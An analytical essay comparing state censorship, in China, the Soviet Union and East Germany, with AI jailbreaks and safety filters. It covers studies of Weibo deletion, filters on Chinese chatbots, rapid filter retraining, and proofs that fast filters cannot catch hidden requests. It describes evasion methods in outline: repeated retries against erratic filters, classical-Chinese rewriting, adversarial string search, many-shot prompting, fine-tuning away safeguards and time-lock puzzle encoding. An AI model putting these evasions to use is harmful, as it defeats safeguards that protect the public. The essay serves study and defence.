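Chinese censors cannot plan a year's social media posts in advance. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) examines which posts they remove. The researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites as soon as they appeared, then checked repeatedly which had been removed. They collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from the first half of 2011 and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Across all topics, censors removed about 13% of posts.

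Political sensitivity explained surprisingly little of this. Censors removed 24% of posts on the topics that the researchers had rated most sensitive, and 16% to 17% on the others. Much larger differences appeared during sudden bursts of discussion. King and colleagues found 87 bursts, identified the event behind each one and calculated a measure they call censorship magnitude:

magnitude = % removed during the burst − % removed at other times

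It averaged 27 percentage points for events with "collective action potential", meaning they involved a protest or crowd, people who had organised one before, or the kind of nationalism that had led to protests. It was −1 point for government policies and −4 for other news. Pornography and criticism of the censors also drew heavy censorship.

When posts about collective action surged, censors removed those that supported the government as well as those that criticised it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodine in salt protected people from radiation led to a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. Censors removed many of the posts about it, although the rumour had nothing to do with the state.

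A censor who removes everything about an event does not need to distinguish praise from irony, so disguising only one's opinion of the event does not help. Classifying events is also much easier than classifying opinions, and two people who sorted the 87 events independently agreed on 86. A vague name for the event may still keep a post from being found, because the censors probably search by keyword before they read posts by hand. King and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that clever phrasing cannot evade censors who read posts by hand.

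### An experiment with 1,200 posts

The 2013 study could not include posts that sites blocked before they appeared. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King and colleagues therefore submitted 1,200 posts of their own to 100 sites. The same assistants wrote posts for and against the government, both about protests and about other news, and used the same keywords in each group. The researchers randomly chose which combination of stance and topic each account would post.

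Writing about a protest or a similar event raised the probability of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the writer supported or criticised the government made no clear difference.

Sixty-six of the sites used software to hold some posts until a censor had read them. The software held 40% of all the posts, and 63% of these never appeared, so this process blocked about a quarter of everything the researchers submitted. Yet it was hardly more likely to block posts about protests, which the government cared about most, and accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference between those posts and others. The software also held posts praising a new anti-corruption policy, apparently because they contained the word "corruption".

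King and colleagues also set up a social media site that only they could use, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The software could hold or block posts based on the user's internet address, earlier posts or last login, and could close a forum at certain hours. None of these settings requires the software to understand a post. The staff also recommended hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The researchers used this ratio to estimate that Chinese companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

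The posts date from 2011 to 2013, and the rule about crowds may have weakened since. Batke and Edelson report in *Service-Level Censorship* that in 2023, official cremation figures that contradicted the government's account of COVID-19 deaths began to disappear from websites. The figures were embarrassing to the government, but they were not a call to protest.

### Deletion within the hour

Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, measured how quickly Weibo removed posts. They picked about 3,500 users whose posts had often disappeared and checked each account once a minute in the summer of 2012. An error message let them identify deletions that only Weibo could have made. About 5% of these happened within eight minutes of posting, nearly 30% within half an hour and about 90% within a day.

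Weibo had reason to watch this group closely, so it may have taken longer to delete posts by ordinary users. Reposts made up 82% of the posts deleted by Weibo or by the users themselves. Weibo was presumably fast partly because it was removing copies of posts that a censor had already judged.

Censors also have very little time for each text. Batke and Edelson cite an employee of a large search engine who said in 2024 that first-line reviewers check more than 10,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves less than three seconds for each, which is not enough to work out an allegory. But a censor who removes a post soon after it starts to spread can prevent most people from reading it, even if the first few hundred understood it.

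### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, one of King's co-authors, sorts methods of control by how they affect the public. Fear works through threats and punishment. Friction slows the spread of information or makes it harder to find, and flooding buries it under other material.

Stanford REAP's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes friction as a tax on information. People who really want to read a banned site can get around the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China, but many others will not bother. The censor does not need to know what a particular page means to a reader, or even to frighten anyone.

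In an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts said that friction and flooding redirect people without making the censorship obvious. Chinese platforms have also made other forms of censorship less visible. By 2012, Weibo was hiding some posts from everyone except their authors, who thought they had published them. In 2016, WeChat stopped telling users when it blocked a message.

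The authorities use fear more selectively. Platforms report some users to the government. A 2021 study by Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller, which Batke and Edelson quote, found that these reports depended more on a user's influence and the number of reposts than on what the post said. A person with few followers can therefore write things that would get a celebrity reported.

These methods can backfire when people notice them. According to *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), people must know about censorship, want the information and have the means to reach it in order to get around censorship. Roberts describes users who first crossed the Great Firewall to look at pictures of pop stars and soon moved on to banned political sites. In Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, she calls sudden, visible censorship the "Achilles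 heel" of friction.

Something similar happened to a printed book in East Germany. Christa Wolf was famous enough to insist that the East German edition of *Kassandra* (1983) mark seven cuts with dots in square brackets. Visitors smuggled in the West German edition, and readers typed the missing words on slips of paper for friends to insert in the right places. All three conditions were present, because the dots revealed the cuts, Wolf's fame made people curious and the complete text was available in West Germany.

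Cases like these attract attention because the censorship failed. When friction works, people never learn what they missed, so a collection of famous failures makes censorship look weaker than it is.

### Language models as censors and as the censored

Chinese censors have begun to use language models for some of their reading. A dataset that leaked in 2025 reportedly contained material for a model meant to flag politically sensitive posts, including satire and historical analogy. Telling a model to look for satire and analogy probably helps it find them, as similar instructions did in Ahuja and colleagues' test of historical allegories. It could also make the model flag ordinary history as political comment.

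Chinese companies must also censor their own chatbots. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five services in March 2025, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They sent each version five times and recorded both the data that reached the user's computer and what appeared on the screen.

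Filters separate from the model blocked between 14 of the 240 versions (Doubao) and 186 (Baidu-Chat). These counts exclude the model's own refusals, so a service with a low count is not necessarily open.

On four of the five services, the input filter blocked the same questions in all five attempts. The fifth service hardly used an input filter. All four filters blocked the question of what "May 35th" means when it was asked in Chinese. The phrase is a code for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen crackdown, so the code no longer got past these filters.

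Output filters were erratic. Of 349 questions that led a service to block its own answer at least once, only 29 did so every time. A model words its answer differently at each attempt and does not always produce whatever sets off the filter. Repetition can therefore defeat even a fairly good output filter. If one blocks an answer four times out of five, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is

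1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

DeepSeek and Qwen sent most of an answer to the user's computer before replacing it with an error message, and sometimes showed it briefly on the screen. Weibo can delete a post after half an hour and still keep it from most of its potential readers. But a chatbot's answer has one reader, who can copy it at once, so the filter has to act before the text leaves the company's servers, even if this makes the answer slower.

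### Updating a filter within a day

Speed also matters because a developer can repair a filter before many people learn how to get around it. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a small filter that checks the input and output of other companies' chatbots. One new jailbreak got past it by rewriting requests in classical Chinese, the terse and allusive language of old literature. Large models can read classical Chinese, but the filter's training data contained little of it.

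Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how Sangfor now responds. Staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, their own tests, research papers and security forums. Software also searches live traffic for unfamiliar subjects. It represents the meaning of each conversation as a list of numbers and compares it with the ten most similar examples in the training data:

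novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over those ten examples

The software groups the most unusual conversations and shows staff any group of at least 30.

Staff take about two hours to confirm a threat and collect at least 30 examples, and the rest is automatic. Other language models write some 4,000 training examples in about five hours, half of them harmless so that the filter does not block everything in classical Chinese. The system then takes about three hours to check the examples and select those that are difficult for the current filter or that it gets wrong, plus some easy ones. Training a new version on these and all earlier examples takes six more hours.

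The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the new version needs extra training. Staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for the same work. A new version goes into service only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score, known as F1, falls when the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. On requests in classical Chinese, the score rose from 72.7 to 96.7.

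Two other cases show why it is important to count both kinds of error.

| New threat | Harmful requests caught, before and after | Harmless requests blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 43% → 99% | 18% → 1.5% |
| Role-play | 97% → 98% | 67% → 1.7% |

The old filter seemed excellent at catching harmful role-play only because it blocked nearly all role-play. The updated filter could recognize harmless role-play, which made it usable.

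Between April and June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the system handled 14 without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a rare language, because the models that write the training examples were not proficient enough in it. Rare languages therefore cause trouble for automatic updates as well as small filters.

The 16 to 24 hours begin when staff start to confirm a threat. Ming and colleagues do not report how long each threat had gone unnoticed before then, or how many harmful requests got through in that time. Someone who uses a private trick a dozen times may never appear in a group of 30. The system also looks only at single exchanges, so it would miss a request spread over a conversation. Fast updates should work best against jailbreaks that many people copy, because a published trick may stop working soon after it becomes popular.

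Sangfor's list of threats also includes "territorial-sovereignty misinformation", on which the filter's score rose from 21.6 to 99.0. In China this category very likely covers statements that dispute the government's territorial claims. The same procedure can teach a filter to recognise a forbidden opinion as quickly as a new jailbreak.

### Closed accounts and identity checks

An AI developer can also act against users instead of texts. The comparison between such measures and historical ones is an inference, and there is little public evidence of how much acting against users reduces misuse.

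Closing a chatbot user's account is the counterpart to expelling an author from the East German writers' association, but it does much less damage and so is a weak deterrent. Expulsion threatened a writer's livelihood, while someone who loses a chatbot account may need only a new email address to open another.

Closing accounts does limit the number of attempts. An attacker who relies on repetition, or on a program that searches for gaps in a filter, will probably set off the filter many times before succeeding. If each new account takes money or time to open, the search becomes more expensive or slower.

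The developer has to allow for false positives, though. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's latest filter, a person who sends 2,000 harmless messages will trigger it once on average, if refusals are spread evenly across users. Closing accounts after a single alarm would eventually punish many of the most active users, so a developer should wait for a pattern or have someone read the messages before closing an account.

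Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. Ablove and colleagues note that Chinese AI services commonly ask for a phone number, and that some accept only mainland numbers, which are tied to identity cards. A determined attacker might still borrow or buy someone else's identity. The checks also end anonymous use, and in a country that punishes speech, they give the authorities a record of who asked about Tiananmen.

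A developer could avoid much of this harm by checking identity only for the most dangerous help. Chemists or security testers who proved their identity could then get details that other users could not. This would help the fireworks professional who got only general advice from GPT-5, and it would restore some of the deterrent, since a known professional has a career to lose. East Germany also gave its approved writers privileges, but it demanded political loyalty in return. An AI company needs to know only that the person has a legitimate use for the information and will answer for misusing it.

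### How far friction and speed carry over

FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a reusable jailbreak in effect measure friction. A high cost should stop most casual misuse. A state censor can be satisfied with deterring most people, but a developer worried about weapons also has to consider the few who persist. For the gravest dangers, friction can therefore only supplement filters that recognise the content.

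Covert censorship is a poor example for developers to follow. A company could secretly give worse answers to users it suspects, so that attackers would get no clear sign that they had met a filter. But a harmless user would have no way of knowing that the answer was bad. A visible refusal at least lets that person rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

Visible refusals can backfire as well. If a company suddenly blocks something that many people do for harmless reasons, those people will notice, and some will switch to a model with fewer safeguards. Roberts's three conditions are easy to meet when people can simply download another model. This is a good reason to block narrowly and explain refusals, even when a broader rule would be simpler to enforce.

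Account rules, identity checks and automatic updates fail when someone runs a model on their own computer. The user has no account to lose and can keep using an old version indefinitely. Batke and Edelson report that a Chinese chatbot gives less censored answers on a foreign server than on one in China, because the separate system that checks questions and answers does not run abroad. Some censorship remains because the company trained it into the model. Safety training also remains in a downloaded model, but a skilled user can remove much of it with further training. A developer that depends on accounts and updates to keep a model safe should therefore decide whether it is safe enough without them before releasing it for download, since it cannot recall the copies.

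## What the cases share and where filtering by meaning fails

When people use a model through its developer's own service, their requests still have to get past safety training and any filters. The six historical devices would challenge these defenses to very different degrees. No published study seems to compare all six with jailbreaks, so both the pairings in this table and the judgments of their closeness are inferences.

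| Device and case | What the writer changed | What it could carry | Nearest jailbreak family | How close | What helped against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word: Weibo homophones | Single names and terms | A hidden subject, with the rest in plain words | Misspelled or replaced trigger words | Close for word lists, loose for models | Readers, human or machine, who go by sound and context |
| Code: the Ai Fen interview | The whole text, by a rule | Exact wording at any length | Ciphers and rare languages | Close | Decoding first, and checking the answer |
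| Story: Soviet allegory | People, place and events | Attitudes, and facts the reader already knew | Metaphor, fiction and role-play | Fairly close for metaphor, loose for the others | Banning subjects, at a high cost; probably checking the answer alone |
| Stated attitude: English irony | The opinion | An opinion | Claims of a good purpose | Loose | Judging the effect of the words instead of the intention |
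| Form: acrostics and verse | Arrangement or genre | A slogan in an acrostic, anything in plain verse | Requests in verse | Loose | Probably training on reworded requests |
| Distribution: the *Encyclopédie* | Where the parts stand | A criticism that the reader assembles | Requests split into harmless parts | Close within one conversation, looser across several | Reading the parts together |

Someone who wants technical instructions needs an evasion method that can convey exact detail, which rules out many of the methods in the table. Using a code or splitting the request into parts works best.

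The developer's greatest advantage over the censor is probably being able to check the model's answer. No historical censor had an equivalent check. Soviet officials, for example, saw the manuscript of *The Dragon* but not what the audience made of it.

### How the historical expectations fared

| What the cases would lead one to expect | Verdict | Evidence from AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A new spelling gets past a word list but not a good reader | Mostly borne out | With disguised Chinese posts, the best model kept over 90% of its correct judgments, but others did much worse |
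| A disguise costs the reader some of the content | Borne out, but less so for stronger models | Jailbreaks cost Haiku 4.5 a third of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 only 8% |
| Reading scattered parts together shows what single readings miss | Borne out within one exchange | Testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's combined filter |
| A more suspicious censor blocks more harmless texts | Borne out | After training on ten disguised examples, one model called over 30% of normal Chinese texts toxic |
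| Verse does not protect a demand that the censor understands | Contradicted | Verse raised the rate of harmful answers from 8% to 43% across 25 models |
| Allegory conveys attitudes better than instructions | Untested | Nobody seems to have compared the two in jailbreaks |
| Irony is little use against a censor who need not prove anything | Untested | Studies ask whether models recognise sarcasm, not whether it makes them comply |
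| Fear of punishment makes people censor themselves | Untested | Companies publish little about what closing accounts achieves |

The expectations that held up aren't very surprising. An engineer who had never heard of Diderot would probably have guessed that a filter should read the question and the answer together. The expectation that was contradicted is more instructive. Censored writers mostly tried to keep censors from understanding them, but a model can understand a request and still answer it.

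Better understanding also does little to help a model resist jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that models' general ability correlated only weakly with their resistance to jailbreaks, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards, which suggests that developers can't wait for smarter models to solve the problem.

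### Jailbreaks without a human precedent

Some jailbreaks resemble nothing in the six cases. In one family, a program repeatedly alters a string of characters and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to comply. The result may be gibberish, with no message that a person could work out, and it succeeds only because of how a trained network happens to respond to it. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the most successful method in Zhu and colleagues' test, uses a similar search against a filter.

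Such strings often depend on their exact characters. The defences that Glukhov and colleagues list include paraphrasing a request before it reaches the model, changing some of its characters at random, and rejecting text that is too improbable. Paraphrasing would be useless against Shvarts's *The Dragon*, because the story would still be about a tyrant.

In another family of attacks, software sends many random variations of a request until one gets through. As with the erratic output filters of Chinese chatbots, even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, for example, an attacker would have a 95% chance of success after 3,000 attempts. The readers who re-encoded the Ai Fen interview also produced many versions, but they made them by hand and wanted people to read each one, while an attacker needs only one version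 to work.

FAR.AI's report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a more systematic version of this. The researchers sorted over 60 common jailbreaks into a taxonomy and built software that combined them automatically. They sent several hundred thousand prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest of four models. Some of the components came from public forums and took about fifteen minutes to find. Limiting the number of attempts should help against this family of attacks even when nobody can predict which variation will succeed.

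A third method fills the prompt with a very long series of examples in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Models pick up patterns from their input, so the model may answer the next harmful question too. A human censor who had just read several hundred forbidden passages would presumably be more alert to the next one.

An attacker can also change the model itself. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) mentions research on removing safeguards by fine-tuning, both from models that anyone can download and from proprietary ones. This is more like replacing the censor than deceiving him. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can inspect the customers' training data and test the results, but it can't do this once it has released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

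### Publishing abroad and open-weight models

Censored writers could also avoid the censor altogether. Soviet authors circulated typescripts by hand, a practice called samizdat, or had their books printed in the West. Christa Wolf's East German readers used a smuggled edition to fill in the passages cut from *Kassandra*. The nearest equivalent for a jailbreaker is to run an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company filter applies.

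Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. To account for the difference between open-weight and closed models, the firm tests proprietary models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models itself, without separate filters, because a motivated user could do the same.

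The comparison is imperfect. A smuggled book already contains what its author wanted to say, but a model has to produce the answer. If the unguarded model is less capable than the guarded one, its answer may be worse, whereas Wolf's West German edition was no worse than her manuscript. Models are also far easier to copy than books were. A samizdat typist could make only a few carbon copies at a time and risked arrest, but anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it perfectly, almost for free and usually legally.

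Safeguards on the strongest models can therefore delay attackers' access to a capability, even if they cannot prevent it forever. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks takes this into account by measuring what an attacker gains beyond existing tools. One example is a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw. A jailbreak also loses value when an unguarded model catches up with the guarded one.

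### Why no program can judge every text

Glukhov and colleagues first set out their theoretical limits on filtering by meaning in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They start with programs because models can write code and a developer may want to block harmful code. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general method can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

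A simpler argument shows why. Suppose a perfect filter could tell whether any program would ever delete a user's files.

1. Take any program Q that does not delete files itself.
2. Write a new program that runs Q and deletes the files if Q ever finishes.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when Q finishes, so the filter's verdict reveals whether Q finishes.
4. The filter could therefore tell whether any such program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case, so the perfect filter cannot exist.

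The proof assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. Real computers have neither, so the theorem doesn't technically apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They cite the long struggle against computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. But the theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program. Developers can still recognise many harmful programs and refuse some that they can't verify.

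The other argument also covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible rule for changing one text into another, that the user may know how to reverse the rule, and that the filter has access only to the answer, not the rule. For any forbidden text and any harmless one, some such rule turns the first into the second, so a cake recipe might be a weapon manual in code. Glukhov and colleagues count a coded forbidden text as forbidden if the recipient can decode it, which means that no answer is safe to pass and the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

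This is a good reason not to rely on an output filter alone. It is less worrying if the filter also reads the request, because the user usually has to explain the code there. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result would not cover such a filter. A user also could not easily ask for the cake recipe, because they would need to know the manual to choose a rule that turns it into that recipe. An ordinary cipher can be chosen without knowing the manual, but its output looks strange.

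### A filter that is weaker than its model

Cryptographers later showed that a coded request need not look strange at all, at least in theory. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that a filter much faster than its model cannot protect every possible model. They used a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that nobody can read it without doing a set amount of computation. The classic version, from 1996, multiplies two secret prime numbers *p* and *q* to get *n*, picks a starting number *r*, and defines the solution as

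solution = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Without the primes, the only known way to get the solution is to square *r*, take the remainder, and repeat this *t* times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent:

*e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), so that solution = *r*^*e* mod *n*

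With the toy values *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, ten squarings give 16. The shortcut gives *e* = 1,024 mod 60 = 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. Real puzzles use very large primes and far more squarings, so the creator can make one in seconds and choose how long it takes to solve.

In outline, the proof hides a request as follows:

1. The attacker locks the forbidden request in a puzzle and converts it into digits that look random.
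2. A small language model writes an innocent prompt. Such models choose their words partly by random numbers, and here the digits from the puzzle take the place of those numbers.
3. The filter sees an ordinary prompt. To tell its wording from chance, it would have to solve the puzzle, and it does not have enough time.
4. The main model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle and answers the request inside it.

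The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that the model has much more computing time than the filter, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in, and that the filter must let innocent prompts through. The first assumption is standard in cryptography, although a quantum computer could break the 1996 version of the puzzle. The difference in computing time is realistic because companies want filters that are cheap to run.

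The fourth step contains the main restriction, because ordinary models don't search prompts for hidden puzzles and the proof has to construct one that does. *Lecture 18* (2026), Marinov and Fitzgerald's notes on a lecture by Gluch, states that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model can already be jailbroken. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem. Ball and colleagues reasonably answer part of this objection. An outside regulator who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for any model, including a badly designed or malicious one, and the theorem shows that no fast filter does.

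They also prove that an output filter can fail, even with more computing time than the model, when an answer's harm appears only after much more work than the filter can do. Their informal example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. A specially built model could also hide dangerous instructions in a harmless-looking answer, and a user willing to wait could recover them later.

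The practical evidence is weaker than the proofs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, tested two small filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard missed 34% of the plain prompts and 66% to 88% of those in simple encodings. ShieldGemma missed 79% of the plain prompts and 78% to 92% of the encoded ones. These figures measure only how many prompts passed the input filter. The paper gives just two examples of the complete attack on a leading model. According to Quanta Magazine, a related method that hides requests in simple puzzles did get forbidden answers from versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. That method exploits the familiar decoding gap and does not depend on the theorem.

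### What the proofs leave open

A developer could get around the theorem with a filter as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to make the filter trustworthy too, and could use it instead of the model. This objection is strong if the model itself is suspect. A company that mainly worries about misuse by its users has more reason to trust its own model and can use it as the filter.

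*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each response, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation for possible harm and assign it a priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

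The reviewer can decode whatever the model can, so a cipher should help an attacker much less. The reviewer may still miss what the model misses, as Karne's filters did. It also assesses the response only after it has been sent, which is too late to withhold it but soon enough to close an account or repair another filter.

A worst-case proof shows that at least one way past a filter exists, but not how much effort it takes to find or how many people could use it. A filter that turns minutes of work into hours will stop many people, although not a patient expert. Davies reported in December 2025 that the institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested, which is consistent with the pessimistic theorems. But for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other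 harmful content.

Most known weaknesses are also more ordinary than the ones in the proofs. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its tests belonged to a known class of attack that already had defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A better reporting system might prevent more misuse in the near future than a filter that can solve time-lock puzzles.

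### How many blocked requests are harmful?

Even a filter that could decode everything would have to cope with the fact that most requests are harmless. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. The filter then correctly blocks a share *rp* of all requests and wrongly blocks *f*(1 − *p*), so the share of blocked requests that are harmful is

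*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

All the numbers in this table are invented. The counts are for one million requests.

| Invented case | *p* | *r* | *f* | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter, little misuse | 0.01% | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Narrow filter, little misuse | 0.01% | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
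| Narrow filter, much misuse | 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

The broad filter stops four more harmful requests than the narrow one, but also about 9,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the four requests concerned a biological weapon, but hardly if they were insults. In the last row, the same narrow filter stops far fewer harmless requests for each harmful one, only because misuse is more common. Filtering in two stages works well for the same reason. The first filter passes on a much smaller set of requests, in which harmful ones are more common, so the second filter's alarms are more often right.

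If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, again an invented figure, the same formula shows that with a detection rate of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%, fewer than 1% of flagged conversations would be harmful. Refusing them all would be absurd, and it would be much more sensible to use the priority scores from self-assessment to decide which ones people should read first.

Developers can reduce false positives by improving a filter, but they also choose how many to accept. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it said it had cut false positives from its weapons filters to a tenth of their original level, CyberScoop reported. For Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls the "safety margin". A request must look very clearly safe to get through, so the filters block many harmless ones. A Soviet editor who cut any passage that might cause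 trouble made the same choice, though mostly to protect himself.

### Four points of failure

Filtering by meaning can fail in four ways, each of which needs a different remedy. First, the filter may be unable to decode the text, as with Belinkov's rare Cossack word or a cipher that only the main model can read. The remedy is to check the text with something that can decode it, whether a larger filter, a probe or the main model itself. According to Ball and colleagues' theorem, a filter much faster than the main model cannot close every such gap for every possible model, but it can close the ones attackers commonly use.

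A filter can also interpret a request correctly and still be unable to tell whether its purpose is legitimate. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters sort requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Breaking into a network is high-risk dual use, since both criminals and the testers whom companies hire do it. The difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission, and even a more intelligent filter could not verify either from the request alone. Anthropic plans to block such requests for Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.

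Benchmarks can miss this problem. Artificial Analysis limits the first version of its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the scores easier to defend, but a model could score very well and still handle doubtful requests badly.

Sometimes each part of a text is harmless and only the combination is harmful. A censor who read a single *Encyclopédie* article could miss harm of this kind, and the same problem arises when a filter checks one piece of a mosaic prompt. The remedy is to read more of the material together, but some business customers don't let Anthropic keep their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new tool that looks for misuse spread across many of these customers' requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

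Finally, a censor may have a rule that catches the forbidden text but also blocks too many harmless ones. Banning the word "accident" removed criticism of the Chinese government's response to the Beijing flood, but also harmless text that used the word. Banning historical subjects kept allegories out of Soviet cinemas, but also films about the state's own heroes. In both cases the censor understood well enough what to look for but had no easy way to separate it from harmless material. A developer in this position can accept more risk, have people review the doubtful cases, or find a narrower sign of harm in the model's answer.

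Even an accurate filter or censor can fail if nobody makes sure that the texts reach it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap in filtering that lasted 11 months. East German writers benefited from a similar gap, because very small print runs were exempt from the permit requirement.

### Hindsight and missing records

Researchers had already published all these jailbreaks before anyone compared them with *The Dragon* or the *Encyclopédie*. Someone who searches several centuries of censorship for a parallel to a known jailbreak will probably find one, much as a reader of Strauss can find a hidden meaning in any clumsy passage. The verdicts on the historical expectations have the same weakness, because someone who already knows the result can easily choose an expectation that fits it.

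Some jailbreaks have no precedent in the history of evading censors, which is some evidence that the comparison is not so loose that it fits everything. A proper test would require people to write down their predictions before seeing the results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) breaks down its results by category of attack. If later editions do the same, someone could predict which categories will become less effective as filters improve.

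The historical record is also missing both successes and failures. Nobody can study hidden messages that no official or scholar ever noticed, which makes evasion look less successful than it was. Loseff added to this bias by leaving out living writers to protect them. But many manuscripts that censors stopped have vanished, which biases the record the other way. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind are missing, so famous cases cannot show how often a device worked.

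Reports on the misuse of AI have similar gaps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company discovered and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so it leaves out users the company never caught, just as the historical record leaves out poets whose acrostics nobody found. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel operations, and warns that they aren't typical.

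Experiments that include failed attempts avoid much of this difficulty. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues knew how many posts they had submitted to Weibo, and Anthropic knows roughly how many times its testers tried to break its filters. Their results apply only to particular posts, models and dates, but they include a success rate. Developers should trust a good experiment on a model over a famous story about censorship when the two conflict.
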